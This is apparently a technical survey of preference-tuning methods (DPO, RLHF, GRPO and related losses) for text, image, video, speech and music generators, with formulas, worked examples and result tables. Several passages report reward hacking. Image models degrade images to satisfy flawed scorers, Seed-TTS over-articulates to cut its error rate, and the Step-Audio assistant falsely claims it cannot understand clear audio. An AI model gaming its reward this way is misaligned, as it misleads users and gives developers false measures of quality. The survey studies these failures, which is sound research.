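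Training on fixed pairs without DPO's weight can ruin a model. In the "unlikelihood" runs, for example, the model produced strings of "when". Online sampling provides some protection because the policy seldom generates a bad answer once it becomes rare, so training seldom lowers its probability further.

Omitting the Bradley-Terry weight can still affect results. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. They argue that GRPO-style rewards give equal weight to pairs the judge already handles well and pairs it gets wrong. Their method restores the Bradley-Terry weight and outperformed GRPO-style training on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction-following and math.

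### Token-level rewards from DPO

Reinforced token optimization (RTO) combines DPO and PPO in sequence. Ordinary PPO receives the reward model's score only at the last token, so the critic has to work out which tokens earned it. RTO first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's log-ratio on each token as a reward for PPO:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

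Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios for a three-token answer are +0.5, −3 and +0.5. The token rewards are 0.05, −0.3 and 0.05. A single score for the whole answer would be −0.2, which doesn't show that the middle token made it negative.

RTO uses the SFT model as the reference in both its DPO and PPO stages. If PPO's KL penalty used the same $\beta$ as the rewards, the best possible policy would be the DPO model, and PPO would gain nothing. RTO therefore gives the token rewards and the penalty separate weights. PPO generates new answers, but the rewards still come from the DPO model, which learned from the original pairs, so RTO adds no new preference judgments.

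### Why online data helps

Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment showed that coverage alone couldn't explain most of the online advantage, and they also tested four other explanations. Their online and offline runs used the same IPO loss, and the online judge had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so the online policy had no additional information about what people prefer. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment.

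To test whether the offline answers were not good enough, the team generated new pairs with the final, high-scoring online policy and trained a fresh policy on them offline. The fresh policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, because good answers helped little when they were far from anything the policy would write.

Offline policies were better than online policies at telling good answers from bad on the original pairs. Their accuracy was 60% to 70%, while that of online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the answers a policy wrote, so a policy can learn to rank a fixed set of answers without learning to produce better ones.

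Online training still did better than offline training when IPO was replaced with SFT on the better of two answers, except on the Chat Arena data. With this SFT loss, however, shuffled data from the online run worked about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap here. Scaling the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

Offline training did benefit from data close to the starting policy. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked much better than pairs from two later stages of online training, even when the later answers were better. This suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit of online training by sampling a dataset from the model about to be tuned. The evidence comes from T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and not from the strongest models of the time.

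### Partly online training and stale judges

Training doesn't have to be fully online to benefit. Tang and colleagues found that slightly out-of-date data did little harm, and SPPO improved over three rounds with only three batches of new answers. Wu and colleagues call this "semi-online".

Some recent experiments favor offline methods. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B for Danish with a fixed reward model. Offline DPO raised the average benchmark score by about 0.6 by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. That is plausible, but a flat score could also mean that the online run learned very little. The offline method trains on the model's own generations, so the result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding about data close to the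 starting policy.

New answers are useful only if the judge can assess them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labeled data for a stronger one. It provided poor supervision online because it could not reliably compare the stronger model's new answers, which differed from those in the offline dataset. Tang and colleagues' preference models also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data they were trained on.

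*D2PO* (2024) addresses this by updating the judge too. It collects a limited number of trusted judgments on the policy's latest answers, retrains a reward model on those judgments, and uses that model to label many more pairs for DPO. Without such updates, a reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance during training. In one test, the method used 500 GPT-4 judgments in total, which cost $60 per run.

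## How are image and video generators tuned to preferences?

RLHF and DPO both need the probability that the policy gives to a whole output, but no one can compute this directly for an image from a diffusion model. Four families of methods avoid the problem. The first treats each denoising step as an action, the second backpropagates the reward's gradient through the image generator, the third replaces the probability with an approximation, and the fourth adds randomness to models that otherwise have too little.

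### The missing probability

Papers on image generation usually write $c$ for the prompt, $x_0$ for the finished image and $x_t$ for the noisy image with $t$ steps to go. At each step, a diffusion model's network predicts a mean, $\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)$. The sampler, which is the procedure that runs the steps, then draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution around that mean with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$. The probability of a single step therefore has a simple formula. The probability of the finished image is

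$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

where the integral covers every sequence of noisy images that could have ended in $x_0$. A text answer has only one such sequence, its own tokens in order. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image model, each noisy image is a compressed grid of 16,384 numbers, so with 50 steps the integral has about 800,000 dimensions.

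Newer open generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models, which pose a different problem. Their usual sampler picks its starting noise at random, but every later step is deterministic, so training has no step probabilities to raise or lower.

### Human judgments of images

Three datasets of human comparisons from 2023 are behind the most widely used reward models:

- **ImageReward** learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
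- **Pick-a-Pic** comes from a web app whose users typed their own prompts and chose between two images. The first release has over 500,000 judgments on about 35,000 prompts, and the second has about 851,000 pairs after removing ties. The reward model trained on it is called PickScore.
- **HPSv2** learned from about 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs of images.

Many papers also use the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of single images. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful image that doesn't match the prompt can score well.

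PickScore is a Bradley-Terry score, usually between 20 and 24. A gain of 1 point predicts that people will prefer the new image 73% of the time.

### Denoising steps as actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat image generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives after the last step. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), needs only the step probabilities. In its simplest form it is REINFORCE:

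$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one value in the image, and the sampler's noise moves it to 0.6. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the prediction toward 0.6. A second version of DDPO makes several updates from each batch, using PPO's probability ratios and clipping.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three separate tasks: making image files smaller, making them larger, and scoring well on an aesthetics predictor. DDPO earned more reward on all three than reward-weighted regression, which trains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives more weight to images with higher reward. The model learned to shrink files by removing backgrounds and to enlarge them by adding fine-grained noise.

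In another experiment, LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded at prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on those prompts alone would have provided no reward to learn from. The model still improved on them by learning from easier prompts. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although no one had asked for that style. DDPO has no KL penalty, and the team did not study over-optimization.

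Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added the penalty. The KL divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities, but the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

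Each term on the right is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The bound can be loose. If the tuned model produced the same images through different intermediate steps, the left side would be zero but the penalty would not.

Fan and colleagues used DPOK to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, at first with a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". Eight human raters consistently preferred DPOK's images to those from reward-weighted fine-tuning, for both quality and fit to the prompt. Without the penalty, the images had over-saturated colors and unnatural shapes. When the team trained one model on 183 prompts, the average ImageReward score on those prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.58, and the aesthetic score stayed about the same. DPOK also corrected the original model's tendency to answer "Four roses" with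 pictures related to the whiskey of that name, and the tuned model drew flowers instead.

PRDP (Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaces reinforcement learning with regression. It generates two images for a prompt and sums each image's log-ratios over all the steps. As in the DPO derivation, $\beta$ times the difference between the two sums should equal the difference between the two rewards, and PRDP minimizes the squared error. If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the sums should differ by 10. Deng and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 prompts, whereas DDPO's experiments used at most 398.

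### Sending the gradient through the sampler

DDPO uses only an image's overall score, without information about which parts of the image earned it. Because a reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can calculate how changing each pixel would change the score and trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. This provides much more information per image, but ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every step, so 50 steps require roughly 50 times as much memory for these results as one step.

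- **ReFL**, which the ImageReward team introduced, runs most of the steps without storing anything. It stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and sends the gradient back through that step only.
- **DRaFT** (Clark and colleagues, 2023) sends the gradient through all the steps or only the last few. It saves memory by training a small set of added weights and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.
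- **AlignProp** (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same savings and varies at random how far back the gradient goes.

Early steps determine an image's layout and late steps determine its details, so a gradient that reaches only the last few steps mostly improves details. Fan and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because the gradient method uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. The gradient method also needs a reward with a usable gradient, which rules out file sizes, object counts and direct votes from people. Following a network's gradient is also the standard way to find images that it misjudges, so these methods can exploit a flawed reward model very efficiently.

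### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, from Wallace and colleagues (2023), trains directly on pairs of images. Its derivation starts from DPO's and makes four changes:

1. It applies the KL penalty to the whole sequence of noisy images. An image's implicit reward is then $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the sequence's probability under the two models, averaged over the sequences that could have produced the image. As in DPO, the term that no one can compute is the same for both images and cancels.
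2. The log-ratio is a sum over $T$ steps. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with $T$ times the log-ratio at one random step and averages the loss over the choice of step. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, this can only raise the loss, so the result is an upper bound.
3. No one knows which noisy images the model would have passed through to reach a given picture. Diffusion-DPO simply adds noise to the finished picture, as in pre-training.
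4. Each step is a normal distribution, so its log-ratio becomes a difference between squared errors in predicting the added noise, $\epsilon$.

The third change is an approximation, so the final loss is not strictly a bound. In the notation of Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\beta T \omega_t \big[\delta(x^w_t) - \delta(x^l_t)\big]\Big), \qquad \delta(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

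where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' predictions and $\omega_t$ weights the steps. In practice, the loss rewards the policy for removing noise from the chosen image better than the reference model does, and from the rejected image worse. Suppose $\beta T\omega_t$ is 1,000, the error on the chosen image falls by 0.0005, and the error on the rejected image rises by 0.0003. The margin is 0.8, and the predicted preference is 69%. The margin would be the same if the errors rose by 0.0002 and 0.0010, so likelihood displacement can happen here too.

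D3PO is closely related to Diffusion-DPO, but it takes its noisy images from the model's own sampling instead of adding noise to the finished image, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). It therefore needs records of how the model generated each image, while Diffusion-DPO can learn from any pair of images.

Wallace and colleagues tuned SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, on the second release of Pick-a-Pic. On one set of test prompts, people preferred the tuned model's images to the original's about 70% of the time. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares several methods on SDXL, including its own, DMPO. These are the scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore on its usual scale:

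| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.03 | 0.51 | 5.99 |
| SFT on chosen images | 22.24 | 0.58 | 5.92 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.56 | 0.76 | 5.99 |
| MaPO (no reference model) | 22.13 | 0.62 | 6.12 |
| DMPO | 22.64 | 0.86 | 5.94 |

The ranking depends on the scorer, since MaPO has the best aesthetic score but nearly the lowest PickScore. DMPO's PickScore is only 0.08 higher than Diffusion-DPO's, which means people are predicted to prefer DMPO's images 52% of the time. In the paper's user study, DMPO beat all the other methods.

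SFT's results depend on how good the dataset's images are compared with the model's own. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which extends Diffusion-DPO to compare images from related prompts, reports that SFT on Pick-a-Pic greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse, although its table shows slight improvements for SDXL on two of the three measures. The paper attributes the difference to the dataset's images, which came from models stronger than 1.5 but weaker than the final SDXL.

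### Adding noise to flow models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, made flow models suitable for GRPO. A flow model's training images are blends, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ runs from 1 down to 0. The network predicts the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$, and the ordinary sampler takes a step of size $h$ by subtracting $hv$. Flow-GRPO changes the step to

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v - \frac{h\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big) + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

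The expression $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the model's estimate of the original noise. The new step removes a little of that noise and adds fresh noise, $\epsilon$. With $a = 0.7$, $t = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, the ordinary part of the step lowers the noise level from 0.5 to 0.4, the correction lowers it further to 0.35, and the fresh noise brings it back to about 0.41. With very small steps, the correction and the fresh noise would balance exactly, so the noisy images at each stage would have the same distribution as before. Each step is now drawn from a normal distribution, so its probability can be computed. GRPO can therefore compare a group of images for one prompt and reinforce the steps that led to the better ones.

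Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO omits the correction from this conversion. Without it, the noise level in the example would be about 0.46 instead of 0.4, and the excess would build up over later steps.

Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Setting the noise level $a$ to 0.1 slowed learning, and very large values ruined the images.

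The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for three tasks. GenEval tests composition by using an object detector to check prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". For text rendering, the reward is 1 minus the share of letters that need correcting, so a sign that reads BAKRY instead of BAKERY scores 0.83. The third task used PickScore. DeQA is a separate automatic rating of image quality:

| Task | Measure | Original | Tuned without KL penalty | Tuned with KL penalty |
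|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text rendering | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| | DeQA | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The rise from 63% to 95% is for composition, and the rise from 59% to 92% is for text rendering. The GRPO survey mistakenly attributes both rises to text rendering.

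Composition and text rendering use checkable rewards, so only the PickScore task is preference tuning in the strict sense. Its gain of 1.59 points predicts that people would prefer the tuned model's images 83% of the time, but the model was trained on PickScore, and no human judges confirmed that prediction. The composition result also calls for caution, because GenEval's own scripts generated the training prompts and its detector provided the reward. The skill did transfer to new cases, with accuracy rising from 0.64 to 0.90 on kinds of object absent from the training prompts, and from 0.13 to 0.48 on drawing five or six objects after training on two to four.

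DanceGRPO, published the same month, uses the same conversion and works with both diffusion and flow models, for images and video. It starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise, so differences in their rewards come from the noise added later.

Both methods give every step in generating an image the same advantage, whether or not that step helped. DenseGRPO, which the GRPO survey describes, predicts the finished image at each step and uses the change in its score as the reward. If the predicted score goes from 20.0 to 21.5 and then to 21.2, the rewards for the two steps are 1.5 and −0.3. TempFlow-GRPO instead generates several continuations from a chosen step and compares the resulting images.

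### How image models exploit their rewards

A text-rendering reward checks only whether the letters are legible, so a model can score well while the rest of the picture gets worse. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show that training without a KL penalty produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds and perfectly readable signs. Learned rewards have other weaknesses, such as giving high scores to extremely saturated images. Some damage is visible only when images are compared. In Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty, image quality held up, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

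GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Images for the same prompt often score very similarly, so the division magnifies small differences. He et al. found that leaving it out helped somewhat.

A KL penalty prevents most of the damage but slows learning, because it also holds back images that deserve their high scores. GARDO makes three changes:

- **A selective penalty.** Two other reward models, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor, also score each image. If an image beats 95% of its batch on text rendering but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its suspicion score is $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. Only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the batch, incur the KL penalty.
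- **A moving reference.** The current policy replaces the reference model whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of updates.
- **A bonus for variety.** GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so bad images earn nothing for being unusual.

The team tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. HPSv3 is a later human-preference model that played no part in training, and both GRPO runs with a KL penalty leave out the division by the standard deviation:

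| Training | Score on the trained task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text: GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text: GRPO, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval: GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval: GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

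GARDO learns the task about as fast as GRPO without a penalty and avoids most of the damage. On GenEval, though, it scores lower on HPSv3 than the original model and much lower than GRPO with a KL penalty. The runs stopped after a fixed number of updates (600 for text and 2,000 for GenEval). Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval with an ordinary KL penalty by training longer, so GARDO's main advantage may be speed. The paper also includes ImageReward and the aesthetic score among its unseen tests, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize.

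### Replay and self-play in 2026

GenEval no longer separates the best methods well. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares published results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. TempFlow-GRPO scored highest, reaching 0.97 in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600 steps to reach 0.95. AWM, which weights the ordinary flow-training loss by each image's advantage, matched Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times faster.

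In *OP-GRPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also aim to speed up training. Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round of updates, although generating them takes much of the computation. OP-GRPO stores the best image for each prompt, along with its denoising steps, and later adds it to a group of new images for the same prompt.

Using old samples makes the training off-policy. If PPO's ratio compares the current policy with the much older one that made the stored image, clipping removes over 40% of the stored samples. OP-GRPO instead keeps the usual ratio for clipping and multiplies the update by a separate correction for the sample's age, so clipping removes 11.8%.

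The last few denoising steps have a tiny spread $\sigma_t$, so a small difference between two policies' predictions can produce a large difference in log-probability. If their predictions for one value differ by 0.01, the typical difference in log-probability is 0.005 when $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, but 50 when it is 0.001. OP-GRPO therefore discards the last steps of a stored image and has the current policy redo them.

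| Task | Training steps | Flow-GRPO | OP-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, best | OP-GRPO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,020 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Text rendering | 720 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PickScore | 720 | 22.19 | 23.27 | 23.32 | 23.64 |

On average, OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final score in 34% as many steps. Their final scores are close, so the gain is mainly in efficiency. The team calls the corrected update unbiased, although each stored image is the best of its group and the correction assumes it is a random sample from the older policy. Using too many stored images made training unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge.

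Hu and colleagues applied Nash learning to diffusion models with Diff.-NPO. In each round, the model generates eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks form the preference pair. The loss is the same as Diffusion-DPO's, except that the reference is a blend of the original model and the previous policy. Using only the original model gives online Diffusion-DPO, and using only the previous policy gives pure self-play. An equal blend worked best overall.

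On SDXL, Diff.-NPO's images beat the original model's in 77.7% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over the five scorers, compared with 74.2% for online Diffusion-DPO. On a second set of prompts, the rates were 77.0% and 72.0%, but Diff.-NPO's images lost to the original model's 54% of the time on CLIP, the scorer that measures how well an image matches its prompt. The same five scorers were also used to choose the training pairs, and no humans judged the images.

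The results also don't show that game theory was responsible for the improvement. The motivation for Diff.-NPO is that human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but ordering eight images by average rank can't produce a cycle. The experiment supports using the blended reference, which could improve online DPO even if every preference fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

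### Video

The same methods apply to video, since most video generators are also diffusion or flow models, but each sample takes far more compute. Wan2.1, an open video model, represents a five-second clip as 21 compressed frames, so each denoising step processes 21 times as many tokens as it would for a still image of the same size. The compute needed for attention, which compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens. Generating a group of 24 clips for a single prompt, with 10 steps each, takes 240 denoising steps. Reward models require further compute, and GARDO leaves open whether its use of extra scorers would be practical for video.

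Rewards for video also have to measure more than rewards for images, because an image reward model that scores each frame separately can give a perfect score to a clip in which nothing moves. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore collected about 182,000 annotated examples, rated separately for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. Training must then balance these goals, since a model can improve one at the expense of another. The Flow-GRPO paper suggests object trackers as a simple way to reward consistent movement, but says that video will probably need better reward models.

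Published gains for video can be hard to interpret. DanceGRPO reports improvements of up to 181% over its baselines on benchmarks that include learned video rewards. A percentage improvement in a Bradley-Terry score means little because the score has no natural zero.

Comparisons of training time avoid that problem. Euphonium, which adds the gradient of a step-by-step reward model to the sampler's direction, converged 1.66 times as fast on video, according to the GRPO survey. Zhang and colleagues tested OP-GRPO on a small version of Wan2.1 and matched Flow-GRPO's final score in 30% of the training time. Their reward measured only whether text in the video was legible, so we can infer little about motion from the result.

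## Does preference tuning carry over to speech, music and models that read images?

The methods for text and images need little change to work on sound, because sound generators work like text or image generators. Some predict audio tokens, each covering a short slice of sound, so PPO and DPO apply directly. Others are diffusion or flow models and need the same workarounds as image generators.

Good preference judgments are harder to get for audio. A listener can't skim a clip, so each comparison takes longer. Speech can also have several faults at once, such as missing words, the wrong voice or flat intonation.

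### A small field that rarely asks listeners

Broukhim, Shen and colleagues screened about 500 papers for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of the 30 analyzed emotion, mostly in speech. Nine, all from 2021 or later, generated speech, music or other sound.

The 6% figure comes from a search for papers that mentioned both sound and preference learning, so it doesn't measure the share of audio research that uses preferences. Of the search results, 157 applied preference learning to something other than sound. The search ended in March 2025 and missed some relevant work. The review's table of recent methods omits Tango 2 and DLPO.

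Of the 11 recent methods in that table, only four learned from human judgments. Another four used a rule to make their preference pairs. ReaLchords, which accompanies melodies, treats a song's real chords as better than chords from a random song. Emo-DPO generates a sentence in the requested emotion and in another one, and labels the first as preferred. Such pairs are easy to make, but a model trained on them learns only the difference that the rule builds in.

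The remaining three optimized automatic measures such as word error rate (WER), which compares a speech recognizer's transcript with the intended words. Models can exploit these measures. Seed-TTS, a speech generator, lowered its WER by speaking slowly and over-articulating, which made it sound less natural. Learned rewards can be exploited too. Step-Audio, a voice assistant, started asking users to repeat themselves or saying it couldn't understand clear audio. Its developers added those replies to the next round of reward-model training as rejected outputs.

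The review suggests that audio may be inherently more subjective than text, because annotators agreed on only 60% of music comparisons but about 75% of text summaries. However, Bai and colleagues found only 63% agreement on the text dialogues in HH-RLHF, so the task may matter as much as the medium.

### SpeechAlign, DLPO and Tango 2

**SpeechAlign** (2024) tunes a speech generator that predicts tokens. The chosen output is a real recording, encoded as tokens, and the rejected output is the model's own version, so nobody has to compare clips. After each round of DPO, the updated model generates new rejected outputs. According to Broukhim and colleagues, listeners' ratings rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth, with larger gains in the second and third rounds than in the first. PPO produced the largest gain in a single round and generalized better to unfamiliar datasets, but it took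 too much computation to run for more than one round. Both methods beat further SFT, and training on 250,000 pairs worked no better than training on 50,000.

The decline in the fourth round may come from the way SpeechAlign labels its pairs. It always marks the recording as preferred, even when the model's version sounds just as good. Once the obvious faults are gone, the two clips differ mainly in ways that listeners don't care about, but DPO keeps training the model to remove those differences.

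**DLPO** (diffusion loss-guided policy optimization) applies reinforcement learning to WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model for speech. The reward is an automatic prediction of how natural a clip sounds to listeners. In place of DPOK's KL penalty, DLPO subtracts the ordinary diffusion training loss from the reward, so the model loses reward if it gets worse at predicting noise. In a listening test, people preferred DLPO's speech 67% of the time.

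**Tango 2** generates sound effects and scenes from written descriptions. Its developers built pairs of clips in which the rejected clip leaves out part of the description or puts events in the wrong order, then trained the model on them with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Tango 2 beat the original Tango and AudioLDM 2 in automatic and human evaluations. BATON, a similar project, asked people to judge each clip yes or no and used their answers to weight the diffusion model's training loss. Of these four methods, only BATON collected new human judgments for training.

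### The same answers, read and heard

Developers of speech models often take a text preference dataset, convert the answers to synthetic speech and keep the original labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. The study used 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people had rated. One group read the answers and another heard them, with about nine people rating each answer from 1 to 100. The two groups preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

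The 53% figure probably overstates the effect of the medium, because some of this disagreement would occur even between two groups of readers. The averages of nine ratings were fairly reliable (0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text, where 1 is perfect), but those figures also reflect differences between prompts, and many pairs of answers were close. When an AI judge rated two answers as similar, a single rater favored the same answer as their whole group only about half the time.

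Hearing the answers still shifted preferences, typically by about 13 points, but the direction varied by prompt. The groups disagreed most on the 40 prompts where an answer made sense only in light of the previous turn. They picked different winners 68% of the time on these, compared with 35% on self-contained prompts. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, so the listeners had to connect a written history to a spoken reply.

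When listeners declared a winner, they also rated the two answers closer together than readers did, with a median gap of 20 points compared with 34. A developer who kept only pairs with a gap of at least 25 points would therefore discard more than half of the listeners' declared preferences but fewer than half of the readers'. In a follow-up test, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the difference between the two groups' gaps, so flat synthetic delivery may explain part of that difference. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for text.

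Text labels are therefore a poor substitute for judgments of speech when two answers are close. The groups agreed more often when preferences were strong, so a developer could keep the text labels for pairs with a clear favorite and pay people to listen to the rest. The study compared judgments rather than models trained on them, so it doesn't show whether relabeling would produce a better model. The chatbots also wrote every answer to be read, and answers written for speech might give different results.

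### Do expert recordings help?

SpeechAlign's approach assumes that a real recording makes a good chosen output. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested this with CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model. They used either audiobook recordings or speech from a larger model, Qwen3-TTS, as the chosen outputs, and CosyVoice's own speech as the rejected ones. The table shows the word error rate, in percent, on audiobook text and on a second test set:

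| Training method | Recordings: audiobooks | Recordings: second test | Qwen3-TTS: audiobooks | Qwen3-TTS: second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 4.27 |
| DPO | 4.59 | 6.33 | 3.27 | 2.60 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 6.58 | 3.22 | 3.29 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.32 | 2.65 |
| NCA | 3.76 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 3.24 |

Using recordings worsened DPO's results, while using synthetic speech improved them. This is likely in part because CosyVoice has to convert the expert's speech into its own tokens, which loses some detail. The conversion removed most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility but very little of Qwen3-TTS's. An automatic quality predictor also rated the original recordings lower (4.07) than CosyVoice's speech (4.36).

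The training method mattered too. DPO and WPO, which gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to produce, depend only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. APO-zero treats them separately and minimizes

$$\sigma(\hat r_l) - \sigma(\hat r_w)$$

If the implicit rewards are 1 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one, the APO-zero loss is −0.46. If both rewards fall by 2, the margin and the DPO loss stay the same, but the APO-zero loss rises to −0.22. APO-zero therefore discourages likelihood displacement. NCA also treats the two rewards separately. When the team lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 with recordings as the chosen outputs, DPO's error rate on the second test reached 63%, while APO-zero's and NCA's stayed below 4%.

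But likelihood displacement doesn't always make speech worse. When the expert's speech came from a recording, DPO made each token of it about 29% less likely, and the error rate rose. When Qwen3-TTS generated the expert's speech, DPO made each token about 27% less likely, but the error rate fell.

Vu and colleagues also tried moving the model toward the expert gradually. In the first phase of this "Bridge" training, the chosen output starts with the expert's tokens and continues with the model's own. With recordings, it reduced the damage from DPO, but CosyVoice was still worse than before training. The results for a second model, GPT-SoVITS, are hard to trust. After Bridge training on recordings, the DPO, APO-zero and NCA versions have exactly the same error rate, voice similarity and predicted quality as the untuned model on the audiobook test, although they differ on the second test. The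 table may repeat the untuned model's results by mistake.

SpeechAlign improved its model using recordings and DPO, so recordings are not always harmful. The two studies used different models, and SpeechAlign's gains were in listeners' ratings, while the other study's main results are automatic measures. Both studies' results are consistent with the finding from text that training works better on outputs close to what the model already produces.

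### A reward model for music

Music has no transcript to check, so automatic rewards have to predict what listeners will like. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an open reward model on about 17,500 human-rated pairs of clips. Existing networks convert the clip and its text prompt into 2,048 numbers, and a small trainable network turns these into a Bradley-Terry score.

On 2,035 held-out pairs, TuneJury gave the clip that people preferred a higher score 70.9% of the time. Its accuracy was about 46% when the two scores were nearly equal and 97% when they were far apart. Higher overall accuracy may be hard to reach. When two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, where users vote between clips, they agreed with each other on 26 but matched the users' votes on only 19 and 21.

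TuneJury's score mostly reflects musical quality. It correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of musicality but only 0.25 with their ratings of how well a clip fit its prompt. It also underrates real music, ranking real recordings third in one comparison of five sources where people rated them highest.

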